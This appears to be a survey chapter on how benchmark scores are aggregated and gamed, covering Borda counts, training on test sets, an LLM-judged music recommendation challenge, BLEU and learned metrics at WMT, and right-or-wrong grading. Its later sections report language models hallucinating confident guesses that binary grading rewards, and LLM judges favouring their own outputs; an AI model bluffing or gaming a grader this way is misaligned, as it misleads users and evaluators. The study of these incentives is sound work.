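Under the Borda count, the order of two teams can also depend on who else takes part. Suppose a team earns one point for each team it beats on a task, and A beats B on two tasks out of three. If they are the only entrants, A wins 2 to 1. If teams C and D also enter, and finish below both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third, B wins 7 to 6.

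| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B now wins 7 to 6, although neither A nor B has changed. With C and D entered, A's one defeat puts it three places behind B, while each of its two victories still puts it only one place ahead. A contestant could exploit this by entering extra systems under other names, chosen to finish just behind its main system on the task where a rival is weak.

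### How many tests a developer has to train on

Organizers of language model leaderboards also have to choose how to combine many tests, and developers there have an additional way to cheat, because the questions and answers are often public and can be included in a model's training data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) analyze this kind of cheating with the theory of elections. They treat each test set as a voter who ranks the models, so training on a test set is like bribing a voter to move one candidate up the ballot. For each model, they calculate the smallest number of test sets its developer would have to train on for it to reach first place.

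They compared four ways of combining the results:

- **Mean:** the average score over all test sets.
- **Median:** the middle score.
- **Pairwise majority:** the top model has to do at least as well as each rival on at least half of the test sets.
- **Mean win rate:** the average share of models that a model matches or beats. Without ties, this produces the same ranking as a Borda count.

Suppose there are ten test sets and ten models. The best model scores 0.80 on every set, the worst scores 0.70, and the others are in between. The worst model's developer can raise its score on any set to 1 by training on it. Training on four sets lifts the model's mean to 0.82, enough for first place. Under the median or pairwise majority, it needs five. Under a Borda count, the best model starts with 9 points per set and the worst with none. Each set the developer trains on gives the worst model 9 points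 and takes only 1 from the best model, so they tie at 81 points after nine sets. The Borda count requires more sets because a first place makes up for only one last place, while under the mean, going from 0.70 to 1 on one set makes up for a deficit of 0.10 on three.

Gordienko and colleagues found a similar pattern in two real collections of tests. They used results for 22 models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks.

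| Test sets a typical (median) model's developer must train on | MMLU (of 57) | BIG-Bench Hard (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The typical model in these collections is far from first place, but a developer has more reason to cheat with a model that is already close. For those models, the advantage of mean win rate is less clear. On BIG-Bench Hard, cheating on five or fewer tasks would be enough for 0.98 percent of models to reach first place under the mean, 0.49 percent under mean win rate and 0.33 percent under pairwise majority. The calculation also assumes that training on a test always produces a perfect score on it and never lowers the other scores, so real cheating would usually work less well.

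They also prove that, under a Borda count, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because ordinary optimization software solved every real case exactly.

Mean win rate has the same weakness as the Borda count in the earlier example, since a model's result depends on which other models are on the list. HELM, a project for testing language models, began with mean win rate because its tests used different metrics. In 2025 it used the mean score for a new leaderboard, partly because of this weakness. Pairwise majority avoids the weakness when comparing any two models, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

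### Twenty songs and a reply

The RecSys Challenge 2026 returned to adding up scores. Entrants built conversational music recommenders. A listener might ask for melancholic darkwave, mention a band, and two turns later want something heavier. The system then has to rank 20 tracks from a catalog of 47,071 and write a reply that explains them. ACM RecSys' *RecSys 2026 Challenge* announces an evaluation of both the recommendations and the replies. An earlier shared task on the same kind of data, Music-CRS Challenge's *Shared Task*, used nDCG, which gives no credit for the reply, as its primary metric.

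Garg, Jain and Fazekas (2026), in *Multi-Modal Semantic Expansion with Constrained LLM Reranking for Conversational Music Recommendation*, give the new formula:

score = 0.5 × nDCG@20 + 0.3 × (J − 1)/4 + 0.1 × lexical diversity + 0.1 × catalog diversity.

J is the grade, from 1 to 5, that a language model gives the replies. Lexical diversity is the share of two-word sequences in the replies that are distinct, so stock phrases lower it. Garg and colleagues describe catalog diversity as the share of unique tracks among all recommendations, but the published scores of about 0.03 fit the share of the whole catalog that was recommended much better.

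If that is how the organizers calculated it, catalog diversity could hardly affect a team's score. The final test had 80 conversations with 20 recommended tracks each, so even a system that never repeated a track would recommend 1,600 of the catalog's 47,071 tracks, or 3.4 percent. With a weight of 0.1, diversity could therefore add at most 0.0034 to the score. Garg and colleagues' figures for three teams show how much each part of the score contributed.

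| Points from | hallucinated (1st) | volart (2nd) | Garg's team (37th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.310 | 0.199 | 0.116 |
| Language model's grade | 0.281 | 0.293 | 0.120 |
| Lexical diversity | 0.096 | 0.093 | 0.082 |
| Catalog diversity | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.689 | 0.587 | 0.321 |

The winner led because its recommendations were better, since the runner-up's replies were graded slightly higher. Lower in the ranking, the replies often mattered more. Team Komekami finished 16th of 40 with a total score of 0.500. Its nDCG@20 was 0.353, compared with 0.397 for the runner-up. The runner-up's better recommendations account for only about a quarter of the gap in total score between the two teams, and almost all of the rest came from the text of the replies.

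### Replies written for the score

Garg's team had its language model write in ten personas, including a late-night radio DJ, a veteran record-store owner, a spoken-word poet and a synesthete who experiences music as colors. The program assigned them in turn to the 80 conversations. The team said it aimed to maximize both lexical diversity and the quality of the explanations. The team also adjusted the model's settings to discourage repeated phrases. The replies reached a lexical diversity of 0.82.

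A listener in one conversation could not notice this variety. The measure compares replies across conversations, so an assistant with a consistent voice scores worse even if every listener likes it. The personas also don't seem to have been the best way to raise the score. In development, a stronger language model with no personas reached 0.86, and its replies were graded 4.95 out of 5, compared with 2.60 for the personas. The team instructed it to repeat the listener's vocabulary, avoid a dozen stock phrases and vary the opening, but left it out of the final entry because of its cost.

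To increase catalog diversity, the team lowered a track's ranking score by a quarter for each earlier conversation in which the system had recommended it, up to three quarters. One listener's recommendations therefore depended on what the system had suggested to unrelated listeners. The team's final entry earned 0.0003 points more from catalog diversity than the winning entry did, but a loss of 0.0006 in nDCG would have canceled that gain.

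*Two Views, One Voice* (Yoo and Yoo, 2026) describes the entry that came third among industry teams. The system chooses tracks and writes replies in separate stages, so the team could change one without changing the other. The reply writer first sorts the 20 tracks by the kind of evidence that supports them, such as a match with the request or with the lyrics. A language model then picks a main track and the facts to mention, and writes the reply. Finally, fixed rules check titles and references. With this new reply writer, the team's score in the final test rose from 0.55 to 0.58. By comparison, the last two refinements to the track ranking had raised nDCG by 0.0043 on the public test data, which would add about 0.002 to the score.

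The writer also works from a sample reply. To collect samples, the team had one language model write replies for 1,000 points in conversations and another grade them. The team then scored each reply, weighting the grade at 75 percent and the novelty of the wording at 25 percent, and kept 18. The official formula uses the same three-to-one ratio, with weights of 0.3 for the grade and 0.1 for lexical diversity.

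Yoo and Yoo write that their results support their design "under the automatic judge" but do not support a claim about human preference, which they did not measure.

### How well the automatic judge agrees with people

A language model used as a judge grades a reply to a conversation against a set of criteria. This costs far less than human ratings, which some contest organizers could not afford for every submission. Three of the 2026 organizers and two colleagues tested the approach on this task in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Evaluating System Responses in Conversational Music Recommendation* (Doh, Sguerra and colleagues, 2026). They had four language models write replies to 20 conversations and collected 400 ratings from 20 music experts, who assessed how personal each reply was and how well it explained the recommendation. The model judges showed "moderate positive alignment" with the experts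 and did better than older methods that compare a reply with a reference text.

Other studies suggest that how well a model's judgments match people's depends on what it has to judge. *Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?* (2025) compared rankings of film recommenders based on a model's judgments with rankings based on people's. The agreement was high, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87, which without ties means that the two rankings put about 93 percent of pairs of systems in the same order. Individual judgments are less reliable. In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the model considered 17 percent of episodes a good match when the users did not. For explanations of recommendations, *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) compared 14 models with 216 people and found a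 moderate correlation between their rankings.

Errors on single items cancel out in a leaderboard comparison if they affect all systems equally, but a contest makes that less likely. Doh and colleagues tested replies from ordinary language models that nobody had adjusted to raise the judge's grades, while entrants in the challenge could submit different reply writers on a practice set and see how the grades changed. The organizers did not disclose which model was the judge, which made it harder to exploit but did not prevent trial and error. By the end, the top two teams had grades of 4.75 and 4.90 out of 5, so the grades hardly separated them. It is unknown whether listeners would also have found the replies nearly perfect.

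### When the correct answer ignores the request

The nDCG half of the score had a different problem. The conversations were between two language models, one playing the listener and the other the recommender, and the correct answer at each point was whatever track the recommender had played next. In *When the Label Ignores the Request*, Suresh (2026) checked these answers in the one situation where a mistake is easy to recognize, when the listener asks for a song by name.

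Suresh found 82 such requests among 8,000 turns in the organizers' development data, and in 41 of them the official answer was a different song. In one, the listener asks for "Mothership Connection (Star Child)" by Parliament, and the official answer is "Intimate Connection" by Kleeer. A recommender that played the requested song first would get less credit than one that played Kleeer's song first.

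The cause was how the organizers had generated the data. The model playing the recommender had a pool of 16 to 32 tracks from one real person's listening session, and it could not repeat any. If the listener asked for something not in the pool, the model had to play a substitute, which happened more often as the pool ran down. The official answer contradicted about a sixth of the requests in the first turn and more than two thirds in turns five to eight.

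Suresh then trained two versions of a recommender, one on the official answers alone and one that also treated the requested song as a correct answer in 1.5 percent of the training turns. The second version put the requested song first in 66 of the 82 cases, compared with 46 for the first. Their official nDCG@20 scores were almost the same, at 0.1914 for the second and 0.1908 for the first. The improvement would barely have shown on the leaderboard because only 1 percent of the turns contain such a request, although naming the song or artist is very common in real music search.

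Garg and colleagues also noticed that when the last three correct tracks came from the same album, the next one did too in 58 percent of cases, compared with a base rate of about 15 percent. Moving the rest of the album to the front of the list raised nDCG on the practice set from 0.277 to 0.388, which is worth more than 0.05 points. They left this reordering out of their final entry because the pattern might come from how the organizers built the data rather than from how people listen to music.

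## BLEU and its successors in machine translation

The organizers of the 2026 music challenge had a language model grade replies because nobody can write down every good reply in advance. Machine translation has the same problem because most sentences have many correct translations. For well over a decade, the field's main automatic score was BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy"), which Kishore Papineni, Salim Roukos, Todd Ward and Wei-Jing Zhu of IBM introduced in 2001 and published in 2002. Unlike most contest organizers, those at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, check their automatic scores by having people judge many of the same translations.

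### Counting shared word sequences

BLEU compares a system's translation with a reference, which is a translation by a professional. It counts n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words, typically up to a length of four, as *N-Gram Matching Metrics*, a page of a research bibliography, notes. Papineni (2002) explains that matches of single words account for adequacy (whether the content is there) and longer matches for fluency. The precision pₙ is the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it, so a system gains nothing by writing "the" over and over. The score is

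BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the translation.

Suppose the reference translation is "The minister said on Monday that the bridge would reopen in March." One system produces the same sentence with "close" in place of "reopen". Another produces "On Monday the minister announced that the bridge would open again in March."

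| | "... would close in March" | "On Monday the minister announced ..." |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 11 of 12 | 10 of 13 |
| Matching pairs | 9 of 11 | 6 of 12 |
| Matching triples | 7 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Matching sequences of four | 6 of 9 | 1 of 10 |
| BLEU | 0.77 | 0.29 |

The good paraphrase scores far below the translation that reverses the meaning. If the paraphrase had shared no four-word sequence with the reference, it would have scored zero.

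The brevity penalty prevents systems from getting high scores with very short translations. All the n-grams of "The bridge would reopen in March" occur in the reference, so without the penalty this fragment would get a perfect score. Because it is half as long as the reference, the penalty lowers its score to e^(1 − 2), or 0.37.

BLEU's inventors meant it to score whole test sets by adding up matches over many sentences, ideally with several reference translations for each. Unlucky word choices then largely cancel out, provided the competing systems paraphrase about equally often. Papineni reports that the scores correlate highly with human judgments and describes the method as "cheap, fast, and good".

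### Tuning systems to BLEU

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) soon adopted BLEU for its annual translation evaluations, which DARPA sponsored. Developers could also run BLEU on their own systems as often as they liked, and in 2003 Franz Josef Och's *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* showed how to train systems to score higher on it.

A statistical system of that period generated many candidate translations and ranked them by a weighted sum of features. Suppose the features are faithfulness to the source, with weight w, and fluency, with weight 1. Candidate X scores −2 on faithfulness and −6 on fluency, for a total of −2w − 6. Candidate Y scores −4 and −3, for a total of −4w − 3. The totals are equal when w is 1.5, so the system outputs Y when w is lower than that and X when it is higher.

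Developers had previously chosen the weights that made the correct translations in their data most probable. Och's program instead finds the crossing points for every sentence in a practice set. BLEU can change only where some sentence's top candidate changes, so the program has to check just one value of w between each pair of neighboring crossing points. It keeps the value with the highest BLEU, then moves on to the next weight. Och tried tuning to several evaluation measures and generally got the best result on each by tuning to that measure. The procedure became a standard step in building a translation system, so BLEU now influenced which words the systems produced as well as how they ranked.

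There is a good case that this helped the field, because a developer could test an idea overnight and compare the result with other people's, whereas a human evaluation took weeks and money. Translation also became much better over these years, as judged by people as well as by BLEU. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported that people found 60 percent fewer errors in translations from Google's new neural network than in those from the statistical system it replaced. But the paper also gives a reason to be cautious about optimizing a metric directly, since training the network to raise its BLEU score improved the score without improving the human ratings.

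### The best translations in sixth place

Researchers have known since 2006 that BLEU can misjudge a whole system. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn found that the entry human judges ranked first in the Arabic-to-English part of NIST's 2005 evaluation came sixth by BLEU score. People had edited that entry's output before submission, which made it read better but moved it away from the wording typical of the automatic systems and, apparently, the references. BLEU also underestimated Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules, in a comparison with statistical systems.

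Their paper also shows how little BLEU constrains a translation. Cutting the bridge paraphrase wherever two adjacent words are not adjacent in the reference gives seven pieces, such as "on Monday" and "that the bridge would". Rearranging the pieces keeps every match inside them, so all 5,040 possible orders score at least 0.29, including "open in March that the bridge would the minister again on Monday announced".

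Callison-Burch and colleagues still considered BLEU suitable for tracking small changes to one system, but not for comparing systems that work in different ways. That is a serious restriction for a headline metric, because contests are held to compare different approaches, and a team with an unusual approach had reason to expect a lower score than its system deserved.

### Learned metrics and choosing among candidates

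Researchers first tried to improve how BLEU counts matches. Some gave rarer words more weight, and the metric chrF compares sequences of characters, so that "reopen" and "reopened" match in part. The larger change was to train metrics on human judgments. COMET, published in 2020, uses a neural network pretrained on text in many languages to turn the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers. Its developers then trained it on thousands of translations that people had scored, until its scores came close to theirs. Such a metric can give a high score to a translation that uses "open again" where the reference has "reopen". Some versions, known as quality estimation, need no reference.

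A better metric is also a better tool for choosing translations. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a system generates many candidates for a sentence, scores each one using the others as references, and outputs the one with the highest average score. If a metric gives candidates A and B a similarity of 0.8, A and C 0.7, and B and C 0.4, the averages are 0.75 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.55 for C, so the system outputs A. With a quality estimation metric, the system can output the highest-scoring candidate without comparing candidates with one another.

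This can improve translations a great deal. Freitag, Grangier, Tan and Liang (2022), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, found that people preferred the output of MBR decoding with a learned metric, although its BLEU score was lower. But it raises the chosen metric by more than it raises quality, for a reason that is easy to follow in steps:

1. Each candidate's metric score is its true quality plus an error, which may be positive or negative.
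2. The system picks the candidate with the highest sum.
3. A candidate can have the highest sum because it is good, because the metric overrates it, or both, so on average the winner has a positive error.
4. Anyone who evaluates the output with the same metric counts that error as quality.

Suppose the true quality of candidate translations of a sentence has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the metric's error has a standard deviation of 3. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the metric score has a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5. True quality then accounts, on average, for 16/25, or 64 percent, of any gain in the score.

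| Candidates per sentence | Average gain in the metric | Average gain in quality | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 10.4 | 5.8 |

The translations improve, but the reported improvement is more than 1.5 times the real one. In practice, the real share can be much smaller, because candidates from one model are often about equally good and the metric's errors then determine which is chosen. If developers then train the model on the chosen translations, it learns to produce whatever the metric overrates.

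Evaluating with a different metric doesn't solve the problem if the two metrics share mistakes. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared metric scores with human ratings and found that learned metrics overestimated the quality of MBR output even when the system had used a different learned metric to choose it. Such metrics are often trained on similar human ratings, which may explain the shared mistakes. People rated the output more highly when the system used several metrics together to choose it.

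### The automatic and human rankings of 2025

The WMT contest of 2025 had 36 teams, and its organizers added 24 well-known language models and online services. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gave an automatic ranking before people had judged any translations. For most languages, the AutoRank score gave equal weight to five metrics: the learned metrics XCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi, and grades from two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A. The organizers rescaled each metric by the gap between the best system and the 25th percentile, so that a few terrible entries could not distort the scale. They then averaged the metrics and rescaled the result so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the number of systems.

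The WMT25 organizers warned that some entrants had optimized their systems for the metrics used to score them, and that the scores could be artificially high. The organizers averaged five metrics to limit this effect, but learned metrics tend to agree with one another, and some teams had also trained on the grading method used for the organizers' language-model judges. The final report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), states that eleven teams used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding.

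Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, led the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people judged. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning on a larger version of XCOMET and on grades from a language model. Professional translators and other bilingual annotators then marked errors in the translations and, for most pairs, scored each passage from 0 to 100. In the human ranking, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first among the machines for one of those 15 pairs, second to fifth for twelve, seventh for English to Japanese and thirteenth for English to Egyptian Arabic. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall in the human ranking.

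Shy-hunyuan-MT typically placed fourth, which is still a good result for such a small model. It was also the best of the small open models for ten language pairs, so training on the metrics evidently did not ruin it. But results can also be very bad, as they were for Egyptian Arabic.

| System | XCOMET | Grade from GPT-4.1 | AutoRank (1 is best) | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.388 | 75.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
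| Wenyiil | 0.337 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.267 | 84.5 | 5.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.265 | 84.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 0.238 | 80.0 | 8.6 | 74.0 |

Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect that the task required. Most quality estimation metrics aren't given the target language, so they can give full credit to a fluent text in the wrong one. The language-model judges were given the target language, and GPT-4.1 ranked the systems more sensibly, though it was also scoring its own translations. It still gave 75 out of 100 to translations that people considered nearly worthless.

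English to Czech gives a cleaner measure of inflation because two systems had nearly equal human scores. Laniqo, whose developers used MBR decoding and quality estimation, scored 66.1, and TowerPlus-9B, which the organizers ran without either, scored 65.8. Their XCOMET scores were 0.608 and 0.505. Laniqo had the second-highest XCOMET score of all the systems, ahead of Gemini's 0.574, although Gemini's human score was 88.7. A single annotator judged this language pair, but GPT-4.1 also graded Laniqo far below Gemini.

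Another comparison is between Command A as its makers released it and CommandA-WMT, a version that a team had tuned on preferences between translations and equipped with MBR decoding. People judged both for eight language pairs.

| Language pair | AutoRank, original | AutoRank, tuned | Human score, original | Human score, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
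| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English to Korean | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| English to Maasai | 7.9 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

Korean scores count errors, so closer to zero is better, and the Maasai AutoRank uses a version of chrF. AutoRank improved for all eight pairs. The human scores rose by more than two points for the top four in the table, hardly changed for the next two and fell for the last two. The tuning changed more than how the model picked its output, so these results can't be attributed to MBR decoding alone. A developer who watched only the automatic score would have seen an improvement in every pair, including Egyptian Arabic, where the human score fell by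 more than half.

The metrics also influenced the human ranking, because the organizers used them to choose which systems people would judge. They had the resources to evaluate about 18 per language pair. They took the eight best small open models by AutoRank, filled the remaining places with the next best systems of any kind, and used AutoRank as the official result for the rest. For Egyptian Arabic, this left out 19 systems. The metrics did poorly there, so people might have rated several of those systems above the one AutoRank placed first.

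### Human judgment and the changes for 2026

The human scores also have problems. When several annotators scored the same translations, the correlation between them ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic to 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai. Serbian has two alphabets, and some annotators marked every word of a translation as wrong because it was in the Latin one, then gave it anything from 10 to 90 points. The professional reference translations reached the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them, which may reflect mistakes by the translators or the tastes of the judges. Averaging over hundreds of passages removes much of this noise, though small differences near the top of a ranking are still less trustworthy than large gaps. Disagreement among annotators cannot explain the gap for Egyptian Arabic, where they agreed almost perfectly.

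For 2026 the organizers took the metrics out of the official ranking. WMT (2026) announced that people would judge every submission except obviously broken ones, with no preliminary automatic ranking. To make this affordable, the organizers planned to choose which translations to judge as the evaluation went along. They also moved to a contrastive method, in which annotators compare translations with one another. Entrants had to follow instructions on matters such as tone, terminology and file format, and ignoring one counted as a translation error.

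WMT continued to study metrics in a separate task. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reported that large language models were good at ranking whole systems, while older metrics with access to a reference translation were better at scoring single passages. By 2026 the language models led on both. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reprints official results for eight language pairs. Agreement on systems is roughly the share of system pairs that the metric and the human judges put in the same order, adjusted for how certain each result is. Agreement on passages is a correlation between differences in their scores.

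| Metric | How it works | Agreement on systems | Agreement on passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Language model as judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | Shared character sequences | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | A variant of BLEU | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET22 | Learned, with reference | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET XXL | Learned, with reference | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| COMETKiwi22 | Learned, without reference | 0.724 | 0.426 |

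A variant of BLEU ranked the systems of 2026 more accurately than the learned metrics that had replaced it. xCOMET XXL, which had helped train the system that led the 2025 automatic ranking, was among the weakest metrics. One plausible reason is that developers now train on learned metrics and hardly anyone tunes for word overlap. If so, BLEU regained some of its value by ceasing to be a target, as Goodhart's law would suggest. The new test conditions may also be responsible, since older learned metrics can't check whether a translation followed its instructions, and the figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

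Language-model judges are now the most accurate automatic metrics, and entrants have started to use them to choose their output. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that prompts its model to translate a text again "to make it better" and then uses a judge to compare candidates in pairs. The judge is instructed to choose the more accurate and natural translation and to ignore length and order.

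A language model used as a judge may also give its own translations higher scores. Tencent's team scored its systems and their rivals by averaging the scores of two judges, one of which was the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in its reasoning mode ranked first on that measure, with 94.1 points out of 100, but ranked fourth when a model from another company did the judging.

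## Right-or-wrong grading and guessing by language models

Most benchmarks for language models ask questions with one correct answer, such as a date, a number or a multiple-choice option. They usually give one point for the correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", which researchers call an abstention. The headline metric is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right.

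Under this rule, known as binary grading, a guess with probability p of being right earns p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Any guess with a chance above zero therefore scores higher on average than an honest "I don't know". A blind guess earns an average of 1/4 of a point on a question with four options and 1/365 of a point on somebody's birthday.

### Where false answers start and why they persist

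Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong grading helps explain why language models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. In one example, the researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers end up choosing models that guess because they compare training methods and model versions by benchmark scores. Suppose model A abstains whenever it is unsure and never hallucinates, and model B is the same except that it guesses when unsure. B will have higher accuracy on almost every test, so a developer who relies on the scores will pick B. They doubt that adding one more test for hallucination would change this. A single test can stop a model from starting every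 reply with "Certainly", because a different opening doesn't lower its scores on other benchmarks, but abstaining lowers its scores on nearly all of them.

Kalai and colleagues give a separate explanation of where the falsehoods come from, which would hold even if nobody ranked models. They trace the falsehoods to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Any such model can serve as a true-or-false test that counts a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They apply this test to an equal mix of true statements and random errors, and prove that the model's own rate of false statements is at least about twice the test's error rate.

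A pretrained model will make errors about facts it cannot tell apart from falsehoods, even if its training text contains no mistakes. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so if 20 percent of those in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. It rarely errs on the capitals of countries, which appear many times. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala had already proved a simpler version of this result that did not include questions or abstentions.

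The proof doesn't make hallucination inevitable, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. Further training after pretraining could teach models to abstain when they are unsure. Pretraining explains why a model produces a false birthday, and binary grading is supposed to explain why post-training doesn't teach it to abstain instead. The second explanation is weaker because, although guessing clearly scores better than abstaining under binary grading, how much this influences developers is an empirical question.

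### How ten benchmarks grade and what accuracy hides

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that nine use binary grading and give no credit for abstaining. The nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, where models repair real software and an admission of failure scores the same as a broken repair. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a bluff can score higher than an abstention there too.

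OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score under binary grading | 22 | 24 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |

By accuracy the older o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

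Kalai and colleagues retested the two models for the 2026 Nature version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent of the questions correctly and o4-mini 20.6 percent. When the instructions told both models always to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini came out ahead, with 21.8 percent to o4-mini's 20.2 percent. The earlier gap therefore came from GPT-5-mini's abstentions and not from a lack of knowledge. But only about one in eleven of its additional guesses was right, since its abstentions fell by about 62 per 100 questions and its correct answers rose by about 6. Binary grading rewards those guesses even though few users would want them.

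### Deducting t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t with each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average value of an answer with a probability p of being right is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

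which is positive only if p is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The 2025 paper gives this deduction as 2, which does not match its formula. A guess at 50 percent confidence scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, and a guess at 75 percent scores 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as abstaining.

| Chance of being right | Binary grading (t = 0) | t = 0.5, deduct 1 | t = 0.75, deduct 3 | t = 0.9, deduct 9 |
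|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The American SAT deducted points for wrong answers for years, and several Indian entrance exams have done the same. Kalai and colleagues go further by proposing that the instructions state the penalty, so that a model can limit its guessing to cases where it is harmless. They also want developers of established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt the rule, because adding a separate test would leave the main scores unchanged.

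The Nature version tests which scoring rules would favor a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With a deduction of 1 point for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28 when the model wasn't told about the deduction, and from 0.18 to 0.30 when it was. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern.

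Kalai and colleagues also report that, with the rule stated, the safeguard no longer lowers accuracy when wrong answers carry no penalty. But in this condition the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which amounts to a different method and makes the result less impressive. Merely stating the rule produced a more interesting gain, raising GPT-5's score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with deductions of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

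### Rankings with a penalty

The best-known benchmark that deducts for errors is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It came out two months after the 2025 paper and cites it. The benchmark has 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one scores −1, and abstentions and partly correct answers score 0. This corresponds to t = 0.5, although the instructions say only that abstaining is better than being wrong. The headline metric is the average score multiplied by 100, which runs from −100 to 100.

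The company also reports a hallucination rate, the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it does not get right. The two measures are linked:

net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy).

The table gives results from November 2025. The scores for a deduction of 3 are calculated from the published percentages and are approximate. The net scores of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku are also approximate.

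| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score (deduct 1) | Score if a wrong answer cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 13 | −67 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 | −57 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | just above 0 | −78 |
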